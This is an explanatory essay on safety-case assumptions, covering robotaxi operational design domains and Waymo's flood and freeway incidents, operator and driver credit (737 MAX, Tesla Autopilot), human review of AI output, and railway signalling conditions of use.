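BSI PAS 1883 (a British specification from 2020) and ISO 34503 (an international standard from 2023) set out how to describe an ODD. Both divide operating conditions into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (the traffic and the vehicle's own movement).

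A short ODD for an imaginary robotaxi service might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|
| Place | Streets on the company's map of one city |
| Roads | Paved public streets with speed limits up to 45 mph; no freeways |
| Speed | Up to 45 mph |
| Weather | Dry, or rain of up to 7.5 mm per hour; no snow, ice or fog |
| Light | Daylight, or darkness on streets with working lights |
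| Time | 5 am to midnight |
| Connectivity | A working data link to the company's staff |

The table omits traffic lights that have lost power, water from a burst pipe, and a crowd leaving a stadium. The author should state whether unlisted conditions are inside or outside the domain. If they are inside, the developer has to show that the car can drive in them, and if they are outside, that it can recognise them and stop. If the author doesn't choose, each engineer may assume that another part of the safety case deals with them.

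Suppose the hazard log has four entries for heavy rain: longer stopping distances, tyres losing grip, spray blinding the sensors, and floodwater too deep to cross. In Goal Structuring Notation, the operational design domain (ODD) would be a context element on the top goal, so it would apply to every claim below. Once the author limits the ODD to rain of at most 7.5 mm per hour, the team can close all four entries as out of scope without changing the brakes, tyres or sensors, and the argument needs no evidence about those hazards.

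The cap also creates a new hazard, which is that the car may be on the road when rain exceeds 7.5 mm per hour. If nobody adds this hazard to the hazard log, the safety case will have no claim about heavy rain.

### Staying inside it

Some limits are easy to enforce. A car cannot plan a route along a street missing from its map, and the company can stop taking bookings at midnight or when it expects bad weather. In May 2026, for example, Waymo paused service in Dallas and Houston ahead of forecast storms, according to Quartz's *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta service* (2026).

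Rain that starts during a trip is harder to deal with. Suppose the car needs four minutes to find a safe place to stop, and a storm can raise the rainfall from 5 to 20 mm per hour in three minutes. The rain then passes the limit of 7.5 mm per hour within about 30 seconds, so the car's rain sensor cannot give enough warning. Forecasts and radar will help with some storms. For the others, the developer has to show that the car can drive for four minutes in heavy rain, which requires evidence about a condition that the ODD excludes.

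Koopman and Widen think recognising that a car has left its operational design domain is even harder than stopping safely afterwards. Machine learning systems have trouble with things that were missing from their training data. For example, a system that has seen too few people in yellow clothing might not detect a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic, or might not recognise the worker as a person. The car could then be outside the conditions it can handle with no sign of this in its own data, and its designers may not have known that yellow clothing was a limit.

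When a car recognises that it has left its operational design domain, it has to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, usually a controlled stop in a safe place. But a car that stops in a traffic lane during a storm may be hit from behind or, as San Francisco's fire crews found, block an emergency vehicle.

### What the limit leaves behind

Suppose passengers request 10 million trips a year from the imaginary service. The company refuses 180,000 of them because heavy rain is already falling when the trip would start. Heavy rain begins during another 20,000, or about one trip in 500. The car detects it in time in 95% of those cases and late in the other 5%. These figures and the crash probabilities below are invented.

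| Situation | Trips | Chance of a serious crash | Expected crashes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain stays within the limit | 9,800,000 | 1 in 5 million | about 2 |
| Heavy rain begins, and the car stops in time | 19,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 |
| Heavy rain begins, and the car notices late | 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 5 |
| Heavy rain is already falling, and the company refuses the trip | 180,000 | none for the robotaxi | 0 |

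A safety case based on the assumption that the car is always inside its ODD would include only the first row, about two crashes a year. The actual total would be about eight, with most of them occurring on 1 in 10,000 trips.

The limit is still worth having. If the company ignored it and drove in heavy rain at a crash risk of 1 in 200, it could expect about 1,000 additional crashes a year. Enforcing the ODD prevents more than 99% of them. Further work would help most if it targeted late detection. Reducing late detection from 5% to 1% would prevent four crashes a year, while perfect driving in good weather would prevent two.

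The table treats each trip separately, but a storm reaches every car in a district at about the same time, so hundreds may need somewhere safe to stop in the same few minutes.

### Koopman and Widen's redefinition of safety

The usual definition of a safety case, from the British defence standard, covers a system "in a given environment". Koopman and Widen point out that people who used such definitions often relied on a human operator to keep the system in that environment. For example, an aircraft's safety case could leave it to the pilot to avoid extreme weather, because the pilot was on board and had the training and authority to make that judgement.

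A driverless car has no human driver to refuse unsuitable trips and respond when conditions change suddenly, so by default the automated system must do both. Koopman and Widen conclude that enforcing the operational design domain (ODD) has to be part of the definition of safety. Otherwise, a developer could call a car safe because it drives well in light rain, even if it could not detect when the rain became heavy.

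One proposal is to drop the "given environment" from the definition of a safety case. The argument would instead have to show that the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints, which are limits on risk or behaviour that the people affected require. A safety case could still make a human operator responsible for enforcing constraints where appropriate, but the assignment would have to be explicit.

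This is compatible with the idea that a claim is testable only under stated conditions. The developer can still state an ODD and make two testable claims, that the car drives acceptably inside it and that the car responds acceptably when it is outside. The second claim is harder to test because "outside" includes situations that nobody has thought of.

Koopman and Widen reject keeping the old wording and reading it more broadly, because companies that mainly want to comply with a standard have a strong incentive to choose whichever reading costs them least. That prediction seems right to me, though companies could read a new definition narrowly too.

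UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous vehicles, still uses the defence standard's definition, but it gives authors long lists of unusual conditions to consider when they describe an ODD. It also requires safety performance indicators (measurements from vehicles in service) and a process for correcting the problems they reveal. The share of ODD exits that the car detects late would be a useful indicator, because the result in the worked example depends heavily on it.

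### Rules in California and at the United Nations

Inside Global Tech reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised new regulations for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* now requires a manufacturer to identify the operational design domain and certify that its vehicles are designed to be "incapable of operating in the autonomous mode" outside it.

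No manufacturer could literally certify this for weather, since a storm can reach a car that is already moving. The regulation seems to allow for that, because the manufacturer must also explain how it identifies weather bad enough to require a stop and how the system reacts once the vehicle is outside its ODD. The permitted reactions include stopping away from the traffic lanes and getting help from a remote driver.

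Each applicant must describe a safety case that covers functional safety, design limitations, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. It must justify leaving out any required core safety information as not applicable. It must also report any occasions when its vehicles became immobilised in the previous 12 months. Robotaxi companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly in 2023, so these reports should give the DMV a much better view of the problem.

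The regulation requires at least 50,000 miles of testing across the intended ODD for most vehicles, which can be too little to reveal that a car detects heavy rain late. If trips average five miles, 50,000 miles is 10,000 trips. At the rates in the worked example, heavy rain would begin during about 20 of those trips, and the car would detect it late about once. The chance that testing would include no late detection is more than one in three.

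Local officials can also shrink the area open to driverless cars during an emergency. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that they can declare a temporary zone that driverless vehicles must not enter and must leave if already inside. A fire department therefore doesn't have to wait for the cars to detect an emergency scene.

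The international rules that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 have two parts, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Countries put the technical regulation into effect through their own domestic procedures (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). According to UN News (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, and their virtual tests must meet strict credibility standards.

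According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark. This is probably the right choice for a technology that has to cope with so many situations. But an assessor then has to notice when a safety case assumes the car will stay inside its ODD, because there may be no standard test that would show, for example, that the car can't drive safely in rain.

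### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the incident. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo applied an interim remedy the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to narrow the system's "approved scope of operation", excluding additional conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. These conditions must have been inside the approved scope when the car drove into the water, since Waymo had to exclude them afterwards. The company changed the ODD first because that was quicker than changing how the car drives. This was a reasonable emergency measure, provided the new limit kept cars away from floods.

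A storm in Atlanta tested the limit a month later. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a trip by Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, whose robotaxi got stuck in water three times. The trip took two and a half hours instead of the usual 20 minutes, and at one point the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed.

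Waymo said the recall's flood measures were in place, but the streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory, which was only one of the inputs Waymo used to monitor the weather. The April restrictions were meant to exclude such conditions, at least on faster roads, so the cars were probably outside their ODD or at its edge, and the company found out late. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported that Waymo had suspended service in six cities by 25 May.

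The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. A rainfall limit is only a proxy for the hazard, which is deep water on the road. The sample ODD above does not define whether a street flooded by a burst pipe on a dry afternoon is inside the domain. Its rainfall limit would not keep the car away, even though that street is as dangerous as one flooded by a storm.

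In November, Waymo had more warning, but its cars still got stuck. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) notes that the company had tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet before it paused the service at around 11 am. One car blocked a flooded intersection in San Francisco, and the water disabled another. Waymo knew the storm was coming, so it seems to have either set the threshold for a full pause too high or taken too long to decide.

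### School buses, dead traffic lights and roadworks

Some failures happen inside the ODD. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. A school bus on a weekday morning is ordinary traffic, so the cars failed in conditions they were meant to handle.

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 is harder to classify. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions videos of Waymo cars stopping at intersections during a power outage. If an ODD describes roads, speed and weather but not whether the traffic lights work, it leaves this condition undefined. The streets are still on the map, so the car may keep accepting trips, even though dark intersections are unlike those in most of its tests. The hazard was already known, since Koopman and Widen had asked in 2024 what would happen if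 a disaster cut the power to traffic signals.

In July 2026, Waymo filed a recall because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zones. The freeway was inside the ODD. Closed sections should have been off limits, but that limit had no effect if a car could not recognise the closure.

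The incursions continued. Paoletto reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the incidents at the construction site involved no injuries or collisions, but the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned the company's driverless cars from all California freeways starting 11 November. Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

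The ban replaced a limit that the car had to detect with one that the company can enforce on a map. Passengers lose access to many miles of freeway where nothing was wrong, but the broader limit is better than a more precise one that the car keeps failing to detect.

### Why a narrow domain can still be a good idea

The freeway ban also shows how an ODD is supposed to change with the evidence. Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before it began offering public rides there in November 2025. That month, the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area from the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose to the whole Bay Area, and from roughly the city of Los Angeles to nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). A year later, the domain shrank because the evidence from freeways was bad. Waymo can still test there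 with a trained specialist in the car, but it must show that its vehicles handle construction zones and emergency scenes before public rides resume.

A developer that starts with a few streets in good weather can gather real data where a mistake is less likely to be serious. If it had to prove its car safe everywhere before carrying passengers, it would probably never start, or would rely on very weak evidence about most places. California's rules support starting small and expanding. A manufacturer that wants to change its approved operating parameters must generally test for at least 25,000 miles in the intended domain and submit an updated safety case.

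However, a passenger who is refused a trip may still travel through the same conditions in another vehicle. In Atlanta, Knudsen eventually finished her trip through the storm in a car with a human driver. If human drivers have one serious crash per 100,000 trips in heavy rain, the 200,000 rainy trips in the worked example would lead to two crashes a year with human drivers and 1,000 with the unprepared robotaxi, so refusing those trips is clearly right. If better software later reduced the robotaxi's risk to one in 400,000, the same trips would lead to one crash every two years, and keeping heavy rain outside the ODD would make passengers less safe.

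## Counting on operators and users to prevent harm

A robotaxi has no driver, but most machines still have an operator or user who can step in when something goes wrong. If a safety case counts on that person, the estimated risk depends on how often the person fails:

accident rate = hazard rate × P(the person fails to prevent the accident)

Suppose the level control on a solvent tank fails once in ten years, and the tank then overflows unless an operator hears an alarm and closes a valve. The tank overflows once in 10,000 years if the operator fails once in 1,000 alarms, but once in 100 years if the operator fails once in 10. A plant with 20 such tanks would have an overflow every 500 years in the first case and every five years in the second.

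To meet a target of one overflow per tank in 10,000 years, an author can either add another safeguard or lower the assumed probability of operator failure from 0.1 to 0.001. Changing the number is free, but it does not make the tank safer.

### How much credit an operator gets in a chemical plant

HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. It considers 0.01 the lowest achievable, and only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them. The tank example's 0.001 is a tenth of that lowest figure.

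A company also has stricter duties when it claims that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by a larger factor. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that reduces the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to 10 needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary alarm. If the company claims a factor of more than 10, the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together count as a safety instrumented system and come under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems.

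The equipment can fail too. If the alarm doesn't sound in 5% of cases, and the operator misses 1% of the alarms that do sound, the valve stays open about 6% of the time. Claiming a 1% failure rate for the whole arrangement would understate the risk by a factor of about six.

Adding a second alarm may help less than expected if it goes to the same operator as the first. If two responses each fail one time in 10 and are independent, both will fail one time in 100. But an operator who was too busy to respond to the first alarm may also miss the second. If that happens in half the cases where the first alarm is missed, both responses will fail one time in 20.

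Even specialists find these probabilities difficult to choose. In a presentation, HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) observed that IEC 61511 mentions human factors but offers little or no help with including them in risk calculations.

### Controllability in cars

Carmakers give drivers a similar kind of credit when they rate controllability under ISO 26262. ISO (2018) divides controllability into four classes:

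| Class | Description | Drivers or other road users who can avoid harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage given | The radio suddenly gets louder |
| C1 | Simply controllable | More than 99% | A window closes unexpectedly, and the driver has to move an arm |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | The engine cuts out in a fast bend |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | The brakes fail |

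A fault that could kill someone in a common driving situation requires development level D if it is rated C3, but only level B if it is rated C1. If it is rated C0, it needs no level, so engineers don't have to set a safety goal for it or derive safety requirements from one.

C0 is meant for events that hardly affect safety or that routine driving can deal with. ISO's example is a car that loses power as it is about to leave the garage. Any driver can put it back in park. But the rating depends on what engineers think drivers will routinely do. If the engineers wrongly rate a dangerous fault C0, it drops out of the rest of the development process.

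ISO 26262 offers some protection against this. When there is reasonable doubt about a classification, engineers must choose the higher class. They must also identify the assumptions behind a rating and validate them in the finished vehicle, including assumptions about events that were not assigned an integrity level. However, they may assume that the driver is licensed, obeys the law and is not tired, so the rating leaves out how well a tired driver could control the vehicle.

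The boundary for C1 corresponds to a failure probability of 0.01, which HSE treats as the best that a trained plant operator can achieve. That figure may be reasonable for drivers, who brake and steer every day, whereas an operator may hear a particular alarm once in ten years. It would be too optimistic for a response that drivers have never practised.

### How many trials it takes

Engineers can test controllability by triggering the fault in front of ordinary drivers and counting how many avoid harm. Suppose that a share p of all drivers would succeed. The chance that n randomly chosen drivers all succeed is pⁿ. To be 95% confident, the engineers rule out every value of p that would make a perfect result less than 5% likely. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 gives the lowest value that remains:

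p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all successful | Controllability shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

A single failure makes the test much longer. With one failure, it takes 46 drivers to show 90% controllability, not 29.

ISO accepts 20 successful trials as adequate evidence for C2, which requires that at least 90% of drivers can control the fault, even though it acknowledges that 20 trials show only about 85%. A fault that 88% of drivers can control belongs in C3, but it would have about an 8% chance of passing this test. That gap is fairly small, and C1, which requires 99%, is the larger problem. ISO says a test for C1 may not be feasible because it would need so many people, and allows expert judgement instead. A manufacturer may therefore need a test to claim that 90% of drivers can cope, but only an expert's opinion to claim 99%.

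The manufacturer's difficulty is real, because even if 99.9% of drivers could control a fault, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one of 299 drivers would fail to control it. But when a test is too expensive, the manufacturer can also choose C2 and develop the component more rigorously.

The calculation applies only to the conditions of the test. Results from 299 alert volunteers who expect something to happen in a simulator are weak evidence of how a driver will behave on the way home from a night shift.

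### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how misleading an unrealistic test can be. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, compares what Boeing assumed pilots would do with what the crews did.

The aircraft had an automatic system called MCAS that pushed the nose down when either of two sensors showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. To stop it completely, they had to use a separate pair of cutout switches.

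Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, need no exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedure they had memorised. The FAA guidance it relied on referred to "immediate action" without giving a time in seconds.

On this basis, Boeing rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The assumption about pilots helped justify a probability limit 10,000 times less strict than the one for a catastrophic failure.

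Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, because they wanted to test the response to MCAS activating for any reason. The pilots therefore received none of the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off.

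The real crews had to deal with those warnings as well. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column started shaking as the aircraft took off, warning of a possible stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly for the last few.

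On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had flown with the same fault. After several nose-down movements, the captain turned the system off with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned the system off again. The crew completed the flight.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the crew also appear to have used the cutout switches. But the aircraft was still out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. The data suggest the switches were on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

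None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. We can't use these flights to estimate how often pilots would fail, because investigators studied them only after crashes. But the flights do show that the simulator test left out conditions that could make failure much more likely.

The NTSB saw this as a wider problem than one company's mistake. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and FAA guidance permitted them and included no clear instruction to consider several alerts at once. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry had found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB's seven recommendations include cockpit systems that show which action matters most, and better methods for checking assumptions about pilots.

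### Drivers who stop watching

Driver assistance can also make the driver less reliable. If a steering system makes dangerous errors one-tenth as often as a human driver would, but the driver becomes 20 times as likely to miss each error, accidents double. An author who combines the new system's error rate with the driver's reliability in ordinary driving would instead predict one-tenth as many accidents.

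US regulators investigated Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching, after repeated crashes into emergency vehicles. Koopman and Widen count at least 14 such crashes, with 15 injuries and one death. They explain that the December 2023 recall addressed two common weaknesses rather than a single reproducible fault. The system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it did not enforce the limits of its operational design domain. Drivers were supposed to stay attentive and use the system only within those limits.

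Courts are now considering how much responsibility belongs to the manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

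In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla was ordered to pay $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

The case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, a business coalition asked the court to throw out the verdict and reject what it sees as a new duty to adopt non-standard car features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment reversed. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida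 AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

The jury's 33% is a share of blame, so it doesn't belong in a risk calculation. Even if the appeals court decides that McGee alone was responsible, a safety case would still have to account for drivers who look for their phones, because they are a predictable part of the risk.

### Components that still expect a driver

The safety case for a driverless car can also carry over assumptions about a driver who is no longer there. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019) collects faults that Kane, Black and Koopman had seen in safety arguments for autonomous vehicles. An excerpt, *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, describes what happens when a company adds self-driving equipment to an ordinary car.

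Suppose the brakes lose power assistance. In the original analysis, the carmaker may have given this fault a better controllability rating because a driver can press harder on the pedal. The self-driving system now has to do the same, but its developers may never have seen that analysis. The system also has to take over other tasks once left to the driver, such as steering after a tyre bursts and finding a way to stop at night after the headlights fail.

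To fix this, the developers should obtain or reconstruct the carmaker's assumptions, then show that the new system can do whatever the driver was supposed to do. If the carmaker won't share its analysis, they should study how each component could fail and look up known defects in similar cars. This may not reveal every assumption, but it is much better than relying on the original car's compliance with ISO 26262 alone.

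Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose measuring whether the car can hand control to a backup system in time, which they call transferability. It has four classes, modelled on the controllability classes. Engineers would assign a class using the lower end of a confidence interval and have to report the number of trials, the type of fault and the driving conditions.

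The proposal also separates what the backup is designed to do from what it can do in a particular place. A car may be designed to pull onto the hard shoulder, but if the shoulder is blocked, it may only be able to stop in its lane. In that case, Shinde and colleagues would require more evidence, a weaker claim or a narrower operational design domain. They don't set acceptance thresholds, so the proposal would improve the evidence but leave open how reliable a backup has to be.

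### People who check AI

For AI systems, the assumed safeguard is often a person who reviews the output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable them to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The postponement of the Act's duties for high-risk systems also applies to Article 14.

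Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider could supply a stop button, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias, and the reviewer might still approve most of the system's wrong answers. For remote biometric identification, two people generally have to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This helps most if the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

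The medical evidence suggests that reviewers can miss far more than one error in ten. In the Kenyan clinics that Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe, 67 of the AI's 115 actively harmful recommendations reached the final medical notes, a failure rate of 58%. With a failure probability of 0.1, only 11 or 12 would have.

A doctor reading AI advice has a harder task than an operator responding to an alarm, because nothing marks the harmful advice. A harmful recommendation in the notes also does not necessarily injure a patient. But a safety case that assumed these clinicians would stop 90% of harmful recommendations would have been badly wrong.

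In the randomised study mentioned earlier, explanations did not significantly protect clinicians who received biased AI advice. A developer who wants credit for an explanation therefore has to test whether it helps people reject bad advice, rather than whether they like it or find it clear.

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, often ask the user's permission before they take a risky action such as deleting files. The overall approval rate doesn't measure how well this safeguard works, because it combines harmful and harmless requests. Suppose users approve 950 of 1,000 requests, a rate of 95%, and 10 of the 1,000 are harmful. If the 50 refusals include all 10 harmful requests, the safeguard blocks every harmful action. If users refuse 50 requests at random, they will probably approve nine or ten of the harmful ones.

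The developer needs the approval rate for harmful requests alone. It could measure this by inserting simulated harmful requests into ordinary work, in a setting where approving one does no damage. If 29 randomly chosen users each saw one and all refused, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of users would refuse such a request. Users should see the simulated request after hundreds of harmless prompts, because by then they may be approving out of habit.

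### When the credit is justified

An operator needs enough time to notice the problem, work out what it is and act. Suppose the solvent tank's alarm sounds 12 minutes before the tank overflows. The operator takes one minute to notice it, three to find the cause and five to reach the valve and close it. That leaves three minutes, which is not enough if the operator is already dealing with another problem that takes five minutes. An earlier alarm or a valve that the operator can close from the control room would make the claim much stronger.

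The signal also has to be clear. Under EEMUA 191, an industry guide that HSE refers to, a safety-related alarm should look different from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay visible while it is active. It should also normally be independent of the control system, so that one fault can't both cause the problem and silence the alarm. The 737 MAX crews had many warnings but no tool to identify the most effective response.

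Training works best when there is one response to learn. The same guide calls for each alarm to have a written procedure that is simple, obvious and always the same. This is realistic for someone operating a valve, but much harder for someone reviewing an AI system's medical advice, since each error may need a different correction. Training can still help the reviewer, but there is less reason to assume that it will produce a reliable response.

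Finally, somebody has to test the response under realistic conditions, with ordinary staff, the usual workload and all the other alarms that the same fault would trigger. If the plant held one unannounced drill a week and every operator succeeded, collecting the 29 results needed to support a failure probability of 0.1 would take about seven months. Supporting 0.01 would take 299 drills, or nearly six years. A sensible rule is therefore to use 0.1 unless there is strong evidence for a lower figure.

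If there is no such evidence, the author can set the operator's failure probability to 1 and check whether the other safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The operator may still prevent accidents, as the crew did on the flight before Lion Air 610, but the safety case no longer depends on the operator doing so.

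## Conditions of use passed to another party

A plant operator usually works for the company whose safety case depends on the operator's response, but in a supply chain the person who has to prevent the harm often works for another company. For example, a manufacturer sells signalling equipment to an engineering firm, which builds it into a station's signalling system and hands the system over to a railway. The manufacturer does not maintain the equipment once it is in service, so its safety case has to depend on the railway to maintain it.

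Railway engineers record these dependencies as safety-related application conditions, which are rules that the user of a component must follow for the component's safety case to hold. No manufacturer can deal with every hazard through the component's design, and a simple rule may reduce risk as much as an expensive redesign. But writing the rule also removes the hazard from the manufacturer's own safety argument, and the rule reduces the risk only if someone further down the chain follows it.

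### From product to rulebook

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, sets out how engineers must hand conditions on. The 2018 edition, which NEN (2018) published in the Netherlands, distinguishes three kinds of safety case:

- A generic product case covers a component, whatever its eventual use.
- A generic application case covers a class of uses, such as a standard design for station signalling.
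- A specific application case covers one installation, such as the signalling at a particular station.

An author who relies on an earlier safety case must either show that the new system meets each of that case's conditions or carry the condition forward into the new case's list. A supplier's assumptions about a generic product's surroundings also become conditions, unless the user's procedures already cover them.

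A new edition of EN 50129 came out in May 2026. The British version, BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), still has a clause on dependencies between safety cases. National bodies have until the end of May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards.

An invented example shows how one party passes a condition to the next. A controller moves a set of points, the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another. If its main circuit fails dangerously, the controller could move the points under a train, so a backup circuit cuts the power to prevent this. The backup can also fail, and nobody would notice until it was needed.

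Suppose each circuit fails dangerously once in a million hours on average, and maintenance staff test the backup every T hours. A backup fault lasts about T/2 hours before a test reveals it, so

hazard rate ≈ 10⁻⁶ × (10⁻⁶ × T/2)

With a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours and the hazard rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The manufacturer claims this figure on the condition that maintenance staff test the backup circuit at least once every 12 months.

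| Document | What its author does with the condition |
|---|---|
| Controller's safety case (generic product) | Lists the yearly test as a condition of use |
| Standard station design (generic application) | Carries it forward, because the design has no automatic test |
| Safety case for one station (specific application) | Assigns it to the railway's maintenance department |
| Maintenance rulebook | Makes it a yearly job, with a record of each test |

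The designers of the standard station could have stopped the chain at the second row by building in an automatic test that ran every night. This would have fulfilled the condition without any action by the railway.

### When a condition is lost or nobody can meet it

Suppose whoever compiles the rulebook leaves out the test. Trains still run normally, because the backup matters only when the main circuit fails. If nobody tests the backup during the controller's 20-year life, the average hazard rate is about 20 times the claimed figure.

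A missing operating rule contributed to a 2006 accident in Emsland, Germany, in which a Transrapid magnetic levitation train hit a maintenance vehicle on a test track, killing 23 people. The manufacturer required staff to set an electronic block on the track during shunting, but according to the court's judgment, the operating rules did not include this requirement.

Sometimes the recipient is told of the condition but cannot meet it. Suppose the yearly test puts the points out of use for four hours, and the station has only three hours a night without trains. The railway could close the line for one night a year, or the manufacturer could divide the test into two parts. Engineers could also recalculate the hazard rate for a test every 24 months, which gives about 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the station's target is 10⁻⁸ per hour, the longer interval is acceptable.

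Each of these solutions requires somebody to go back to the analysis. It is much easier to carry the condition forward and leave the maintenance department to discover the problem. NEN's text requires conditions to be fulfilled or "correctly addressed to operation and maintenance", and a careless author could think that naming the right department on the list satisfies the second option.

### A calculation error that became a rule

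Engineers can also use a condition to work around a defect in their own product. In *Misuse of safety cases*, Weits and Stanghellini (2019) describe a signalling system that reserves a route for each train and lets the signaller release it by hand. Releasing a route is dangerous if a train is already too close to stop, so the system needs the approach distance. A minor error in calculating these distances led to a new rule that signallers could release a route by hand only when they knew that no train was approaching, or that any approaching train was at a standstill.

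The rule stayed in place for a long time because of a decision not to update the generic application. Once an independent assessor has approved a safety case, any change invalidates it unless the engineers repeat the assessment and approval or show that the change is insignificant. Weits and Stanghellini say insignificant changes are hard to identify in practice, so the "safe" reaction is to leave an approved version alone. Updating the case is also slow, because it usually consists of Word documents full of references to other documents.

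They warn that they have simplified and perhaps distorted their examples, and they call the paper partly "a work of fiction", so it can't show how often this happens. But the incentive they describe is plausible, because the supplier would have to pay for a correction now, while the signallers bear the burden of the rule a little at a time.

Suppose signallers release routes by hand 2,000 times a year and overlook an approaching train once in 1,000 releases. The rule then fails twice a year. That rate may be tolerable for the six months it takes to prepare a correction, but over ten years it adds up to 20 failures. The railway can reach that total without anyone deciding to accept it, by postponing the correction one year at a time.

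Repeating the assessment is still a sensible requirement, since a hasty correction could introduce a worse fault. A better remedy is to reduce the work that a correction requires. Weits and Stanghellini want engineers to keep their safety records up to date continuously and to treat the safety case as a snapshot of them, so that small changes don't require anyone to reopen a large document. A condition used in place of a repair should also refer to an open entry in the defect log, so that the defect stays visible and the engineers know to withdraw the condition when they fix the defect.

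### Writing a condition that people can follow

The number of conditions can grow quickly. If a station uses 15 products with 20 conditions each, its designers have 300 conditions to fulfil. Even if they fulfil 80% of them, the railway is left with 60. When many of those are trivial, staff may stop taking the list seriously and overlook the few that prevent a collision.

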